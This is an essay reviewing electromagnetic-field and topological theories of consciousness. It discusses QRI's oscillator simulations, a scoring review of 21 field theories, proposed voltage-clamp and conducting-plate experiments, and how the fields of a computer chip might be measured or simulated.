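In 2023, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy said they were writing a technical companion paper on closed boundaries that might occur in simplified brain anatomy. Their April 2024 slides described the next steps as "resource pending". In his 2026 essay, Gómez-Emilsson listed what a real test would require and wrote that none of it was "in hand".

The closest thing to the companion paper seems to be a forthcoming chapter for a *Journal of Consciousness Studies* collection, which the two discussed at a Copenhagen conference in October 2026. Qualia Computing's *QRI Copenhagen Meetup on October 23rd; and Reflections on Models of Consciousness^7* (2026) summarises its five-step framework, which asks a theorist to specify the physical medium and its mathematical description, define how the medium changes, establish which transformations preserve the relevant structure, construct the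 division into segments, and explain what each segment means as an experience.

This checklist is useful for stating any theory of boundaries precisely, but it doesn't test one. The post also says that the difficulty of explaining how spread-out activity becomes one experience has led them to explore nonclassical physics. If the relevant structure turns out to be quantum, a classical model of the brain's field would not capture it, and the first stage of the 2023 programme would need a different design.

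The modelling published so far uses networks of oscillators. *From Neural Activity to Field Topology* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2025) describes simulations in which a "coupling kernel" sets how strongly two oscillators influence each other based on the distance between them. Some kernels bring neighbouring oscillators into sync, while others push them out of sync. The oscillators are arranged on flat grids, circles and branching shapes, and the simulations treat their states as electrical activity and draw the magnetic field around them.

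Gómez-Emilsson hypothesizes that the psychedelic DMT pushes near neighbours apart and pulls more distant ones together, and that a related drug, 5-MeO-DMT, pulls all of them together. In the simulations, the DMT-like rule produced many vortices and anti-vortices, and the 5-MeO-DMT-like rule often left one large vortex or a smooth field. He thinks these results match reports of crowded, complicated experiences on DMT and of boundaries dissolving on 5-MeO-DMT.

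The match is weak evidence about brains, because oscillators that pull one another into step will produce a smoother pattern in almost any medium. The simulations are also two-dimensional, and a pair of defects can enclose a region more easily in two dimensions than in three. Gómez-Emilsson said that a full three-dimensional electromagnetic simulation was in development and that validating the ideas would still take a lot of work.

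The 2025 model also doesn't settle whether the subject would survive in a smooth field. If the drawn pattern included the subject's own edge, smoothing it completely would remove the subject. Some people describe the peak of 5-MeO-DMT as nothing at all, but others describe it as everything at once. For the proposal to hold, the outer edge must survive while the structure inside disappears, and a simulation that shows the edge and the inner structure separately would be a better test.

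Qualia Research Institute's *On Attention as the Management of Electromagnetic Field Lines* presents another simulation, in which electric field lines come from combinations of vibrations in a square plate. The modeller sets the strength, frequency and phase of each vibration by hand. The simulation shows what a field might look like if it behaved this way, but uses no brain measurements.

The slow progress is partly due to a lack of funding. In November 2025, the institute was seeking $1.5 million for its whole 2026 research programme, according to Qualia Computing's *QRI Research Revealed*. That is less than 1/500 of the cost of the Mars mission in the 2023 comparison.

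### How the rivals compare

The other field theories are at an early stage too. For a 2025 review, Percy and colleagues searched 289 papers in Scopus and more than 300 theories of consciousness catalogued on a website, and used language models to look for others. They kept 21 theories that treat fields as real physical things, fit within physics or build seriously on it, and give fields a central role.

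Percy and colleagues then scored each theory's answers to seven questions, such as what sets the edge of an experience and how information crosses that edge. A score of 0 means little or no discussion, 1 a general principle or analogy, 2 a clear idea without a quantified mechanism, and 3 a specific mechanism with some measurable quantities. An answer scores 4 if it is complete enough to assess people and machines directly, and 5 if robust experiments have validated it.

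On the question of boundaries, seven theories scored 3, thirteen scored 2 and one scored 1. The theories that scored 3 were those of McFadden, Pockett, Keppler, Ward and Guevara, and the Fingelkurts brothers, plus two that rely on quantum effects. Pockett's theory received the only 4 on any of the seven questions, for explaining how information becomes conscious. No theory scored 5 on any question, because no experiment has directly tested and confirmed any of the proposed mechanisms.

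The topological proposal isn't among the 21, but by the same standard its account of boundaries would probably score 2, because it has a clear idea but no quantified mechanism. That would put it level with most of its rivals and behind seven.

*Electromagnetic field theories of conscious experience*, a more recent review, identifies a further difficulty. Neural activity and the surrounding field depend on each other so closely that their effects are hard to separate. Pockett and Keppler have each proposed an experiment that would change the field without changing the neurons.

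### Pockett's voltage clamp

*The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness* (2012), in which Pockett proposed a specific shape for conscious fields, sets out seven predictions. The proposed test uses an extracellular voltage clamp, a device that measures the voltage outside cells and injects current to cancel its changes. The neurons would keep firing, but the local field would disappear. If Pockett is right, the experience would disappear too.

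Durand's group has done something similar at one place in a slice of tissue. A patch of human visual cortex one centimetre square and 2.5 millimetres thick would need about 250,000 electrodes spaced 0.1 millimetres apart. The clamp would also shift the voltage across each membrane slightly, so it would change the timing of firing at least a little.

More seriously, Pockett doesn't require conscious fields to influence neurons, so the person could report seeing the same picture even if the experience had gone. If the report did change, the clamp must have altered neural firing somewhere, and a theory based on neurons could explain that too. The experiment is therefore a better test of CEMI theory than of Pockett's, because McFadden predicts that removing the field will change what neurons do.

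A clamp could count against the topological proposal if it opened the person's pocket but removed only what the clamped patch of cortex contributes to experience. For example, the person might lose a small part of the visual field but still see, hear and feel everything else together. Their experience would then be unified without a closed edge. Pockett would expect this kind of local loss.

### Keppler's plates

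In Keppler's test, as Percy and colleagues describe it, researchers would surround a group of microcolumns (narrow vertical groups of neurons) in the part of the cortex that handles touch with thin, perfectly conducting plates. The plates would change which vibrations of the vacuum field can exist between them, and so prevent the coupling that Keppler thinks experience requires. If he is right, the neurons would still respond to a touch on the matching part of the body, but the person being touched wouldn't feel it.

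No material conducts perfectly at body temperature. Inserting plates would also cut nerve fibres, so a loss of feeling could come from the damage. If neurons throughout the brain behaved as before, the person would still report the touch, as with Pockett's clamp.

Comparing metal plates with mica plates of the same size would control for the damage and distinguish Keppler's theory from the topological one. Little current passes through small metal plates in the brain at the frequencies of brain rhythms, so both materials would bend the brain's field lines in nearly the same way. Metal and mica behave very differently at the far higher frequencies in Keppler's theory, which include microwaves of about 30 billion cycles per second. If people lost the feeling of touch with metal but kept it with mica, the result would support Keppler's theory and count against the topological one, because the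 slow field would have almost the same shape in both cases.

### Agency and field strength

Researchers could test some predictions of CEMI theory without cutting anything. Because the theory ties the sense of agency to the field's influence on neurons, that sense should vary with the field's strength and coherence. Percy and colleagues suggest that in the 200 milliseconds before someone freely moves a finger, the field in the motor cortex should be strong enough to affect local neurons and should predict the movement. Such effects should also be rarer during mind-wandering than during a demanding video game. Patients who already have electrodes in their brains for epilepsy could take part.

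Researchers have known since the 1960s that a slow voltage builds up over the motor areas before a voluntary movement. A stronger field at that point would therefore be easy to find but hard to interpret, because any theory on which neurons prepare movements together predicts it. To show that the field matters, an experimenter would have to strengthen or weaken it from outside and find that people felt more or less in control of the same movement.

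A defender of topology could accept a positive result, because agency concerns what a subject controls, not where the subject ends. The result would be a problem only if researchers also mapped the field. If the sense of agency varied smoothly with field strength and stayed the same as pockets opened and closed, the boundary would have no visible role in the kind of action that Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think it evolved to influence.

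### Measuring a machine's field

Machines are easier to study than brains because engineers know where every wire is. Percy and colleagues suggest measuring the electric and magnetic fields with small probes that respond in three directions. Repeated measurements at many points would build up a picture of the fields over time. The probes have to be small enough not to blur or disturb the fields, which is hard in a chip whose wires are tens of nanometres apart. Measuring from outside the chip would again mean solving the inverse problem of inferring the fields inside.

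They also suggest calculating the field from the chip's design with a finite-difference time-domain solver. This kind of program divides space into small boxes and uses Maxwell's equations to update the electric and magnetic fields in each box, one short step of time after another. With boxes of width $\Delta x$, the calculation stays stable only if each step is no longer than

$$\Delta t = \frac{\Delta x}{c\sqrt{3}}$$

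Boxes 10 nanometres wide allow time steps of about $2\times10^{-17}$ seconds, so one tick of a 3-gigahertz clock takes about 17 million steps. The wiring of a chip 2 centimetres square and 10 micrometres deep would fill about $4\times10^{15}$ boxes. A computer doing a billion billion operations a second would need roughly a month and about 100 million gigabytes of memory to simulate one tick. Researchers could realistically simulate a small block of the chip, or use simpler equations that ignore waves.

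Such data could show whether a chip's field contains closed surfaces, how large they are and whether they affect any bits, but not whether any of them is a subject. In people, researchers can check a proposed threshold against what the person reports. A chip's output stays the same when its field changes shape, so a threshold taken from human brains, or worked out from theory, would remain an assumption for a chip. For example, Percy and colleagues suggest that, in a machine, the stable stretches of EEG in the Fingelkurts brothers' theory could be replaced with stretches longer than the time the slowest signal takes to cross the device, but no experiment on the machine could confirm that this was the right choice.

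An experiment could nevertheless test the physical claim that a closed edge blocks signals within its own frequency band. A pair of large coils can produce a nearly uniform magnetic field that reverses 40 times a second, and a small coil at the centre, driven in exact opposition to that field, would create a closed spherical edge at that frequency. The experimenter would then vary the small coil's current slightly while a detector outside the sphere recorded the field. Superposition predicts that the detector will pick up the change whether the sphere is open or closed. That result would count against only the topological proposal, because no other field theory needs a closed surface to contain anything. The equipment would cost a few thousand dollars.
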